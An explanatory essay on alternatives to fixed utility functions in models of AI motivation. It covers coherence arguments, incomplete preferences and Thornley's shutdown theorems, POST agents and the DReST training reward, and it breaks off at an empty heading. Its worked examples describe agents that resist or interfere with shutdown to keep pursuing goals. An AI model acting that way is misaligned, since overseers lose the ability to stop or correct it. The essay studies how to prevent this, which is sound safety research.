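# Models of AI motivation that replace a fixed utility function

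## Utility functions and the two predictions drawn from them

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Decision theorists use such functions to describe rational choice. Many arguments about advanced AI assume that a future AI system will always pick the action with the highest average utility, according to one function that never changes. Two predictions are drawn from this assumption. The first is that the agent will seek power, almost regardless of what its function rewards. The second is that if its function differs even slightly from human values, the future it builds will be worth almost nothing by human standards.

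Everyday work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, makes the same assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, assumes that a reward or utility function captures what those people prefer. Researchers also tend to describe the feared failures as a mismatch between the function a system learned and the one its designers intended. Other models of motivation exist, and some are older than the worry about AI. Whether the two predictions also hold for them depends on which parts of the utility-function model each prediction needs.

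### From preferences to numbers

An agent prefers X to Y when it takes X to be more desirable, and it is indifferent when it takes each to be at least as desirable as the other. If an agent can rank a finite set of options without gaps or cycles, we can assign the options numbers that rise with the ranking. Those numbers represent only the order of the options, so their averages are not a reliable way to compare options that involve chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two coin flips. The first leads to an outcome numbered 2 or 4, and the second to an outcome numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. Relabeling the 5 as a 10 keeps the ranking of the four outcomes the same but raises the second average to 5, which makes the second flip look better.

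So the numbers have to carry distances as well as order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to measure the distances with gambles. Suppose a hungry agent prefers a hot meal (A) to a sandwich (B), and a sandwich to nothing (C). Offer it the sandwich for certain, or a gamble that yields the hot meal with some probability and nothing otherwise. At 99% it takes the gamble; at 5% it keeps the sandwich. Say it is exactly indifferent at 70%. Put nothing at 0 and the hot meal at 1, and the sandwich has to score

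u(B) = 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The middle part of that line is the gamble's expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. For a gamble L that gives outcome Oₖ with probability pₖ, the general formula is EU(L) = Σ pₖ u(Oₖ). An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the largest sum. Once the sandwich has a utility of 0.7, the formula determines choices the agent has not yet faced. The agent will give up the sandwich for an 80% chance of the hot meal (0.8 against 0.7), and will prefer a 40% chance of the hot meal to a 50% chance of the sandwich (0.4 against 0.35).

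The end points of the scale are arbitrary. If getting nothing has a utility of 10 and the hot meal has 20, the sandwich gets 17 and every choice stays the same. Utilities therefore have no natural zero, and a future "worth almost nothing" is one near the bottom of some agent's scale, where the top is the best attainable future.

All this presumes that the agent judges gambles by averaging. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the averaging from four conditions on preferences, now known as their axioms:

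- *Completeness.* For any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B. (Without this, the search for the 70% could go on for ever.)
- *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with X as one of the prizes to the same gamble with Y in that place.

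An agent's preferences over gambles satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles as the agent does. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

People break these axioms without seeming foolish. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many also prefer 33 tickets at $2,500 to 34 tickets at $2,400, with nothing on the rest. But the two choices differ only in the prize on 66 tickets, and within each choice that prize is the same for both options. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 in the first choice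 to prefer the 34 tickets in the second, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits the answers people give. Completeness has a different weakness. If a preference is whatever the agent picks when it must pick, completeness holds automatically. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, an agent may have no such judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that anyone should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

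The usual argument for expecting AI systems to follow the axioms more closely than people do is that an agent that violates them will sometimes accept dominated options, which are worse than an available alternative by every standard the agent has. The standard example is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it started with. A capable enough system, the argument goes, would stop accepting such options.

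### Three claims that travel together

Even if that argument is correct, it is unclear what follows about the system, because "the AI's utility function" can mean three things. The weakest claim is about description, that an observer can find a utility function that fits the system's choices. A stronger claim is about mechanism, that something inside the system scores outcomes and selects actions by the score. The third claim is about constancy, that the function stays the same across contexts and over time.

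One of these claims can be true of a system while another is false. Physicists can describe the path of a thrown ball as the one that makes a certain quantity stationary, but no part of the ball computes that quantity. A navigation app does score routes and pick the best, so the claim about mechanism is true of it, but the claim about constancy is false because the driver can switch from the fastest route to the cheapest one.

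The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that the agent can be *represented* as maximising expected utility, but not what mechanism produces its choices. It also does not show that the utility function will stay constant. The AI researcher Richard Ngo observes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that the axioms constrain preferences at a single moment, and that no theorem implies that an agent will keep the same function over time. Ngo does expect very capable systems to keep theirs. The better an agent is at getting what its function rewards, the more it stands to lose, as judged by its current function, if that function changes. This is a good reason to expect constancy in an agent that already ranks futures by one function, but it does not show that training will produce such an agent.

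Arguments about AI risk usually need a utility function to do more than describe a system's behaviour. The essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* defines and rejects a stronger version, in which a system's decisions approximate maximising the expected value of "a single fixed utility function over states". The words "over states" matter more in this definition than they seem to.

### How the claim about description becomes empty

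Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, provided that outcomes may include the system's own actions and the whole history behind them. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives the recipe. Take any policy, meaning the whole mapping from what a system observes to what it does. For each history h and action a, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

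Suppose a utility function awards a point each time an agent does what a given policy prescribes. That policy earns a point at every step, and any other policy earns less. A machine that never does anything is therefore a perfect maximiser of a function that awards a point for each idle step. Knowing only that the machine perfectly maximises some utility function gives no information about what it will do.

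Ngo considers forbidding the trick by restricting what counts as an outcome. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to reach Berkeley and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, the traveller may simply like round trips. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at one instant, the traveller has paid $150 to be back at the start, and the preferences look cyclic. But no theorem requires outcomes to be snapshots. The restriction would also exclude sensible goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, because a single snapshot need not contain enough information to tell whether that happened. Even with snapshots, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, having grown older and formed new memories. Ngo later lost confidence in the exact definitions behind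 this analysis but stood by its broad thrust, which is all that matters here.

The obvious remedy is to limit what may count as an outcome, or to prefer simple functions to contrived ones. This can give the claim about description some content again. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turned one version of this remedy into a measurement. They compare drawing a policy at random from all policies with drawing a random reward function and then finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that the second procedure is more likely than the first to produce it. They generated 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions, gave half of them optimal policies and half random ones, and trained classifiers to tell which was which. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed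 in the same state. Policies rated as more goal-directed did so less often, so the idle machine would presumably rate near the bottom, as it should. However, these are toy environments and, by design, the measure does not cover what goes on inside the system, so a high score would not settle the claim about mechanism.

Another reply to Shah is that training restricts which preferences a system can have. Developers reward systems for results, so a preference for expensive round trips would not last long. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about training and does not follow from a theorem about consistent preferences. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the related position that pressure towards consistency pushes systems towards goals, even if it doesn't guarantee them.

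### What the two predictions need

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as power and survival. Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, credits the observation to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro and states that a wide variety of utility functions favour similar actions in most circumstances. For example, money, computing power and continued operation help with both curing a disease and making paperclips. This reasoning requires three things of the single fixed utility function. It must reward results in the world, because a machine whose function favours idleness has no use for money. It must rank either staying in operation or shutting down above the other. It must also guide the agent's later decisions, because resources gathered now serve the current goal only if those decisions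 still aim at it. Theorems about power-seeking make parts of this reasoning precise, under their own assumptions.

Value fragility is the thesis that a future intensely optimised for values slightly different from one's own would be worth little by one's own. In *Value is Fragile*, the best-known statement of the thesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a future that does not inherit human morality reliably and in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". If a utility function gives no weight to something people care about, an agent maximising it will sacrifice any amount of that thing for any gain elsewhere, however small. This argument, too, depends on the agent having a single fixed function. Because the function combines everything the agent cares about into one total, everything can be traded off, and because it never changes, the agent pushes in the same direction for as long as it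 has power. An agent that cares about several things with no fixed rate of exchange between them, or that stops pushing when the context changes, doesn't obviously fit the argument. It may still produce a bad future, for instance if none of the things it cares about matter to people.

### Five alternatives

Several of the replacements come from outside AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention utilities that are lists of numbers or intervals, which can represent incomplete preferences, and random utility models, which are widely used in marketing research and treat a person as maximising utilities that vary randomly. Closer to machine learning, *Contra "Strong Coherence"* proposes that the values of real intelligent systems are contextual influences on their decisions. The table sorts the candidates by the assumption each gives up.

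| Model | What takes the place of the fixed utility function | Assumption it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete preferences | A ranking with preference gaps: pairs of options where the agent lacks a preference, and still lacks one after a small improvement to either | Completeness |
| Objectives with several components | A separate score for each objective, sometimes with a strict order of priority among them | That one number can hold everything the agent cares about |
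| Distributions over utility functions | Many possible functions, each with a probability | That one definite function lies behind every choice |
| Influences that depend on context | Learned influences on decisions, active in some situations and not in others | Constancy across contexts |
| Dispositions of a whole policy | Stable tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, whatever produces them | That something inside the system scores outcomes |

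The rows overlap, since an agent that has several objectives and no way of weighing them against each other will usually have preference gaps as well. If the same objectives have a strict order of priority, so that a lower one counts only when all the higher ones are tied, the gaps disappear. But continuity then fails, because no chance of a gain on the lower objective, however large the gain, can make up for even a tiny risk to the higher one.

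## Incomplete preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern completeness axiom, so no utility function can represent its preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged in 1944 that a person may be unable to decide between two alternatives. They said that dropping the axiom would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they did not develop.

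### How a preference gap differs from indifference

Suppose a musician has job offers from an orchestra and a school, and prefers neither. If the musician is indifferent, one more dollar a year from the school should make it the preferred offer, just as anyone indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will take the one that comes with an extra cent. More likely the dollar changes nothing. The sweetening test distinguishes indifference from a preference gap by slightly improving one option and checking whether the agent now prefers it. If the agent still prefers neither, it has a preference gap, though a large enough improvement may well create a preference.

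Gaps in preferences can also cover a range of probabilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, repeats an example from the economist Robert Aumann in which someone prefers cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the gamble when coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability in between at which the two are equally good. Similarly, the hungry agent who was exactly indifferent between a sandwich and a 70% chance of a hot meal might instead have no preference anywhere from 60% to 80%. The sandwich would then have no definite utility.

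An agent that chooses at random, or that fails to notice the extra dollar, can give the same answers on this test as an agent with a gap in its preferences. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact rationality conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness. Much of the data that developers use to align AI systems can instead hide a real gap. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), people who compare two outputs generally have to pick one and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. A perfectly rational person with a gap may then look like someone with complete preferences who makes mistakes.

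### One ranking from several utility functions

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, worked out the vector idea that von Neumann and Morgenstern had left alone. Give the agent a set U of utility functions instead of one. For any two gambles p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where p ≽ q means that the agent finds p at least as desirable as q, and E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to the function u. The agent strictly prefers p if every function rates p at least as high as q and at least one rates it higher. If two functions disagree about which is better, the agent has a preference gap.

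Their theorem shows how little of the standard theory depends on completeness. A transitive ranking of gambles over a finite list of prizes can be represented by a set of utility functions exactly when it satisfies independence and a continuity condition. The proof also covers some infinite collections of prizes. The agent still evaluates gambles by averaging, but it does so once for each function. The set is essentially unique, since two sets represent the same preferences only if rescaling, mixing, adding constants and taking limits produce the same larger set from each.

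Now take an agent with two utility functions and three options, and write the two scores side by side:

- A = (3, 1)
- A+ = (4, 2)
- B = (1, 3)

The agent prefers A+ to A because A+ is higher on both scores. A is higher than B on the first score but lower on the second, so the agent prefers neither. Improving A to A+ does not change this, because B is still higher on the second score, by 3 to 2. If A were improved to (4, 3) instead, the agent would prefer it to B.

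No assignment of a single number to each option can reproduce this pattern. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant "equal utility", anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom. Pepperoni and mushroom would then have equal utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni. In our example, B corresponds to anchovy.

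An earlier paper, Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's in which a single function gives a higher expected value to whatever the agent prefers. Adding our two scores yields such a function: A gets 4, A+ gets 6 and B gets 4. It correctly ranks A+ above A, but it also ranks A+ above B and A equal to B, and the agent does neither. The sums alone don't show which options the agent leaves unranked. A 2002 version of the Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok paper, under the pen name Manolo Sr., gives this as the main drawback of Aumann's approach.

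A set of utility functions can represent a coalition, with one function for each member, or a single person with conflicting values. A decision maker may also be unable to rank two options because they know too little about them, as Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) describe in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*. Later theories account for this by allowing a set of probabilities alongside the set of utilities.

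### The coherence argument

The usual reason for expecting capable AI systems to have complete preferences after all is the coherence argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as expected utility maximisers.

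Arbital's well-known *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens with the question of why an AI would care which formalism is popular with academics. It answers that departing from expected utility leaves an AI worse off.

Our example shows how incomplete preferences are supposed to harm an agent. The agent starts with A+. A trader offers B for it, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again because it has no preference between them. If it accepts both trades, it goes from (4, 2) to (3, 1), which is worse on both scores, and gets nothing to make up for the loss.

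The weak point in this argument is that the agent's preferences allow both trades without requiring either. The agent could keep A+, or it could stop at B, in which case the trader has only swapped one thing for another. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing and agrees that it is a poor way to exploit anyone.

### No theorem establishes the first premise

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the first premise of the coherence argument, often presented as a mathematical result, is not a theorem. The theorems cited in its support do not establish it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the later representation theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey give conditions under which a utility function exists, but they do not involve dominated strategies. Cox's theorem and the "Dutch book" results (about sets of bets that guarantee a loss) constrain an agent's degrees of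 belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Suppose an agent can name the price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no round trip ever earns a trader money. One can then prove that the agent's strict preferences do not run in a circle. But an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences. Some critics found Thornley's charge overstated because a plain English summary can't list every assumption of a theorem, and they thought knowledgeable readers had understood completeness to be one of them. That dispute is about wording, since both sides accept that the theorems assume completeness and do not prove it.

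The first premise therefore rests on money-pump arguments, which need assumptions about how agents choose over time. The most careful one comes from Gustafsson, whose pump doesn't rely on the agent happening to make the wrong trades. Let the agent hold A+ = (4, 2), and let a trader make up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay a small fee, ending with (3.9, 1.9).
2. Pay a larger fee, ending with (3.8, 1.8).
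3. Swap A+ for B, (1, 3).
4. Swap A+ for a slightly worse version of B, (0.9, 2.9).

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps A+ without paying a fee. But a cautious agent that reasons backwards from the last offer pays the small fee at the first. At the fourth offer it faces a gap, so it might accept or refuse. At the third offer it is therefore safer to take B, since refusing might lead to the worse version of B and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to B. The second offer is then a choice between (3.8, 1.8) and B, which is another gap. At the first offer, accepting is safer because refusing might lead to the larger fee and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to (3.9, 1.9).

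If this argument for completeness fails, that also weakens the arguments for other axioms. Gustafsson's money pump for transitivity assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, and on Thornley's reading, so do the arguments for independence and continuity.

### A rule that blocks the pump

Thornley avoids this problem with a choice rule under which an agent that has turned down some option X never chooses anything it prefers less than X. In the simple pump, an agent that has given up A+ for B will refuse A, because it prefers A+ to A. In Gustafsson's version, an agent that has refused the small fee cannot pay the larger one, and an agent that has refused B cannot accept a worse version of B. The agent ends with A+ or B and pays nothing.

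The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, given three conditions: its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule forbids C because C is worse than some X the agent turned down earlier, and this forces the agent to take D, which it likes less than C. By transitivity, D is also worse than X. Every option ahead was therefore worse than X, so an agent with foresight would have taken X. An agent without foresight may still end up with a dominated result, but the fault then lies in its knowledge or reasoning.

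Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this idea into a series of theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences neither compel nor permit it to accept a sure loss. The agent's preferences can be intransitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as desirable" comparisons includes a strict preference. Under the rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan strictly dominated earlier.

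The results depend on how the agent plans. An agent that makes a fresh plan at every step is invulnerable when it knows how each choice will turn out. It is also invulnerable under uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that reasons backwards from the end of the decision tree is invulnerable even without that condition. Its rule must refer to earlier plans, however, because Petersen also proves that the corresponding rule without that reference can leave the agent with a dominated result. The framework assumes finite decision trees and definite probabilities, and some proofs require preferences that stay fixed as the agent moves through the tree.

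A second group of results, which leaves out chance events, covers surprises, where a branch that seemed to end turns out to continue. If the continuation offers no new outcomes, the agent can still choose among all the outcomes that were acceptable at the start. If it offers new ones, the agent loses some of this freedom. For example, an agent that has given up A+ for B must refuse a surprise offer of A, although it has no preference between A and B. Petersen proves that if the outcomes divide into groups, such that the agent can compare any two outcomes within a group but none across groups, it can still choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are groups. In our example the groups are {A, A+} and {B}.

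Adding a single outcome can break the sorting condition. If the example also included an outcome with scores of (0, 0), the agent could compare it with all three of the others, because it is worse than each of them, and the outcomes would no longer sort into the required groups. A ranking based on several utility functions will often include an outcome that is bad on every score. Another of Petersen's theorems doesn't need the condition. It shows that an agent with transitive preferences can still choose freely among any available outcomes that are mutually incomparable and that no other outcome beats, which in the expanded example includes A+ and B.

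### Choices that depend on the past

The drawback of this protection is that an agent's permissible choices depend on what it gave up earlier. Suppose two agents with identical preferences each hold B and are offered A. One was given B at the start, and the other gave up A+ to get it. The first may accept the offer and the second must refuse, although they have the same options and the same future.

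Gustafsson thinks that a rational agent would not choose in this way, because once A+ is out of reach, the agent should consider only the options that remain and ignore having passed up A+. He concedes that his argument for completeness needs this principle. If rationality required agents to stick to a plan unless they preferred to leave it, the argument would fail.

The objection has some force as an account of human rationality, but it is much weaker as a prediction about machines, which is what the coherence argument requires. The second agent loses nothing by its own standards when it refuses a trade it did not want, while accepting would leave it with less than it once had. It is hard to see why competitive pressure would remove this habit. The need for memory is more of a worry, because an agent that forgets what it has turned down loses this protection.

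Treating "A after giving up A+" as a different outcome from "A" would make the agent's choice depend only on the outcomes in front of it, not on its history. But it would also let outcomes contain the whole past, and then Shah's recipe applies and any behaviour counts as maximising something.

### Would advanced systems avoid exploitation anyway?

The second premise of the coherence argument has received less attention. The philosopher Adam Bales accepts that developers will work hard to make AI systems capable, and that this will tend to make the systems less exploitable. Bales doubts that it would make them completely unexploitable, because full immunity to exploitation has drawbacks and brings smaller benefits than one might expect.

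Vulnerability to money pumps harms a system only if someone exploits it. To do so, a trader has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods in question. Most real exploitation works by other means, such as threats, false information or a better understanding of the market, and a perfect expected utility maximiser is as vulnerable to these as any other agent.

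On the other side, effort spent making a system's preferences consistent can't go into improving, say, its grasp of finance. Exact maximisation is also computationally intractable when the system describes the world in fine detail, so we can expect an approximation at most. The least familiar drawback Bales raises concerns AI systems that build their own successors. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences has to lack one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, even though the first system prefers C.

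Bales adds that successful institutions tolerate such inconsistencies. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when every director's preferences are consistent. Boards still vote, presumably because cycles rarely hurt them or because the advantages of voting outweigh the harm. The comparison is suggestive at best, since a company cannot retrain its directors the way a developer can retrain a model.

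Bales concludes that systems will probably move some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in the situations they encounter most often and where exploitation is a serious risk. Grace's argument that there is pressure towards consistency is compatible with this. The pressure looks even weaker for preference gaps, because an agent that follows Thornley's rule can keep its gaps and avoid money pumps.

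### When several options are permissible

A utility function with no ties picks out one best option, but incomplete preferences usually permit several. Under the standard rule, maximality, an agent may choose any option as long as it prefers no other available option to it. For example, an agent that prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and either of them, may choose A+ or B but not A. The model does not specify how often the agent will choose each, so an agent that always takes B fits it as well as one that tosses a coin between A+ and B.

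Petersen therefore separates what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent actually does. Suppose a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along. In reply to Petersen, John Wentworth objects that what matters for safety is the agent's actual behaviour. If the agent settles on a plan at the outset and then acts as though it had complete preferences, the fact that its preferences also permitted another plan offers little reassurance.

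The objection is strongest when the agent has a fixed rule for choosing between options that its preferences do not rank. Suppose it always picks the permissible option with the highest total score. It will take A+ over B every time, and its choices will match those of an agent that maximises the sum of the two functions. The sweetening test would find no gap in its behaviour, whatever its internal workings. To get a distinct prediction from incomplete preferences, we also need to know how the agent chooses between unranked options, and whether a small improvement to one of them would change that choice.

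## Incomplete preferences and resistance to shutdown

Elliott Thornley proposes training an agent with incomplete preferences to choose at random between a shorter and a longer working life, two options it does not rank. No improvement to either option, however large, would make the agent prefer it. The aim is an agent with no reason to resist shutdown, even if its other goals are badly wrong. None of the other four alternatives to a fixed utility function has led to a training method aimed so directly at part of the power-seeking prediction.

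*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition makes the problem hard, since a system that does nothing would meet the others.

### Where completeness enters the shutdown theorems

Thornley proves three theorems about such agents. The first connects what an agent prefers to what it does about the button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing or try to cause it. These actions change the probability that someone presses the button, but not what would follow in either case. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to cause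 one. The proof makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two gambles does not depend on which other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges its present actions by what it predicts it will do next.
- It does not care about tampering with the button as such, so two histories that differ only in whether it tampered are equally good.
- Moving probability between prospects that it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
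- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

The theorem's six assumptions do not include completeness. An agent with a preference gap between the "pressed" and "unpressed" outcomes can satisfy all six, and the theorem then implies nothing about what the agent will do.

The second theorem adds completeness, which rules out nearly all such agents. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the other options available, any lack of preference between two options is exact indifference, and the slightest improvement to either option breaks it. Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and for a given length of life it prefers more facts to fewer. Of the 36 possible pairs of one short life and one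 long life, the agent can be indifferent in at most six. In at least 30, it has a preference about when it shuts down and so, by the first theorem, a reason to interfere with the button.

The third theorem, which also assumes completeness, shows that an agent may interfere with its shutdown even at a sacrifice if it is patient, meaning that it will give up something now for more later. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that it considers discovering 50 facts and then shutting down just as good as discovering 50, idling for a step and then shutting down. It will then give up all 50 facts to avoid an early shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will give up more to avoid shutdown, and patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

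To avoid the theorems' conclusions, a designer must make the agent violate at least one assumption. The natural candidate is the third, which the agent would violate if it were trained to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley thinks this can be only part of a solution. No simple formula defines tampering, so an agent penalised for particular methods may learn to avoid only those methods. The dislike may also be strong enough to last through training but too weak to hold when the agent meets an unusually large opportunity. This leaves completeness as the assumption to violate.

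### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is, roughly, one possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

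"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This definition addresses Wentworth's worry about agents whose preferences are incomplete in theory but who act as though they were complete. An agent that always chooses the longer of two lives counts as preferring it, and so fails POST.

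Suppose a POST agent cares only about paperclips. Between two lives of the same length, it always picks the one with more paperclips. Between a short life with five paperclips and a long life with a million, it picks at random. Ordinary preference gaps are narrower. The musician who couldn't choose between the orchestra and the school would presumably take the school's offer if the salary doubled, but no number of paperclips would make the agent prefer a life of one length to a life of another.

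### From POST to neutrality about shutdown

Thornley argues that competent agents in the real world will always be choosing between gambles that leave the same lengths of life possible, rather than choosing a length outright. This is a reply to the objection that an agent that picks at random between a short life and a long one might also resist shutdown at random. For example, resisting might give a 99% chance of a late shutdown and allowing it a 1% chance, but both lengths remain possible either way. If the agent gave some length a probability of exactly zero, then under the standard rule for updating beliefs no later evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would accept absurd bets against that length.

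The argument therefore has to extend POST from trajectories to gambles, which requires some further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy. It then adds the principle that an agent will not give anything up to change the odds of outcomes it has no preference between. If an ice cream shop gives away a free cone and spins a wheel to decide the flavour, a customer with no preference among the flavours will not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. In the same way, an agent with no preference between lengths of life will not give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this property Neutrality. More exactly, if option X is at least as good as option Y for every possible length of life, and better for at least one, the agent always chooses X.

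The paperclip agent shows the difference this makes. People want to shut it down, and resisting would cost it one paperclip.

| | If shutdown comes after one step | If shutdown comes after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) |

An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the number of paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields an average of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips, while allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options one column at a time. It allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip in both columns, although its goal is just as misguided as the maximiser's.

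This result depends on resistance leaving the agent with fewer resources for making paperclips. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because resisting takes time, energy and computing power. An exception would be an agent that builds its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. Several independent shutdown mechanisms would guard against this kind of accident. The problem is harder if the agent treats having resisted and survived as a sign of its own power. It might then expect ten paperclips in the lower right cell instead of two. Resisting would then be better in one column and worse in the other, so Neutrality would no longer rule it out. Thornley expects such an agent to resist only openly and with little effort, since surviving with little effort would be even better evidence of power. That is a reasonable guess about the agent's beliefs,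 but it is not part of the proof.

Columns also disagree in most ordinary decisions. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late. For these cases Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Let u_l(X) be the expected utility of option X given that the agent's life has length l. An expected utility maximiser ranks options by Σ P(l | X) u_l(X), where P(l | X) is the probability of length l if it chooses X. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ranks them by

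Σ u_l(X),

which leaves the probabilities out. In the example, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. Such a person still saves and plans. Designers can also adjust the relative scales of the u_l so that the agent acts as though early shutdown were unlikely.

Training gives these agents incomplete preferences between lives of different lengths, but if Thornley is right about capable agents, they never face a choice between such lives once they are in use. Their preferences are complete over the choices they do face, and a single sum ranks their options. They are still not expected utility maximisers, because they violate the independence axiom. They are neutral only about the timing of shutdown, so a neutral paperclip maker still has reason to acquire money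 and factories if these yield more paperclips for a given length of life.

### How the DReST reward works

Standard reinforcement learning tends to produce an agent that takes the same best action whenever it is in the same situation. To get random choice, the designer needs an unusual reward. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a team that includes Thornley, train agents with one called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. It works as follows:

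1. The agent plays the same environment many times in a row (32 times in these experiments). Each run is a "mini-episode".
2. The agent cannot observe or remember which lengths it chose in earlier runs.
3. The reward for a run is the value of what the agent collects, divided by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The best long run therefore earns no more than the best short one.
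4. A discount then lowers the reward if the agent has already chosen that length too often.

For a coin of value c, the reward in run number i is

r(c) = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

With λ = 0.9 and two available lengths, the discount factor in the first run is 1. In the second run it is 0.9^(1/2), or about 0.95, if the agent repeats its choice, and about 1.05 if it switches. If the agent chooses the same length every time, the factor shrinks to about 0.2 by the 32nd run. Alternating would avoid this, but the agent would have to remember its last choice. Without that memory, the agent does best by choosing at random with equal probability in every run, which keeps the factor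 close to 1 on average. Earlier work by Thornley and others proved more generally that, over any series of two or more runs, a policy that maximises expected reward chooses each available length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

### What the trained agents did

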